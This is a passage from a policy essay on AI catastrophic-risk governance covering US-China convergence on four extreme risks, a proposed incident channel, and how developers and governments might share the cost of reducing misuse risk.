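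The committees say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. If an attacker used a Chinese model with such capabilities, the American developer might also be a but-for cause of the attack. A panel would have to decide whether being copied without permission counts as a contribution. The developer probably should not be blamed unless it neglected reasonable precautions, but its role still makes it a useful place to intervene.

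### Where Washington and Beijing agree

GCSP's July 2026 opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that the major powers are converging on four extreme risks: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. It describes loss of control as the most debated of the four and the hardest to define. The Inter-Parliamentary Union lists the same four risks in its announcement of a session on extreme AI risks.

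Governments seem to agree most easily when the culprit is a common enemy. In May 2026, according to the article, the US Treasury Secretary said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Neither government takes the blame under such a protocol. A limit on loss of control would constrain each country's own leading companies, which may partly explain why it is more contested. The article's simpler explanation, that the science is uncertain, could also be true.

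The list of four also omits cascading failures among ordinary deployed systems, which make up half of the mass-casualty risk in the invented example. A treaty based only on what governments already agree about would give banks, hospitals and their regulators few duties.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The official sentences it quotes do not define an incident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. A shared definition would be a modest next step, and negotiating one would test whether the two governments can agree on events for which their own companies would be responsible.

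### Causing a risk and paying to reduce it

Knowing exactly who causes a risk does not settle who should pay to reduce it. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is more to blame than anyone else but will not pay for prevention. The cheapest protection may also depend on people who did nothing wrong. Suppose that companies selling made-to-order DNA could cut the misuse risk by one point by spending $100 million a year on screening customers, while restrictions on open-weight models would cost $5 billion for the same cut. Governments should start with the screening, and they could still charge the publishers of the models for it.

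The 1992 UN climate convention refers to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", so a country's duties depend on both what it has emitted and what it can afford. On similar grounds, an AI treaty could ask rich countries with no frontier developers to help pay for vaccines and early detection of outbreaks. Poorer countries could reasonably refuse, since they would share the danger and receive little of the profit.

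Developers should pay something for the risks they create, because otherwise they have less reason to avoid them. One compromise is to charge companies according to the risk they add and spend the money wherever it reduces risk most. Nobody can estimate a single model's risk precisely enough to set an exact fee, so governments would have to use rough indicators. If catastrophe is defined as extinction, they might charge mainly for the largest training runs. If the definition includes mass casualties, they would also have to charge for releasing open-weight models and for running AI in critical services, which would spread the cost over many more companies.
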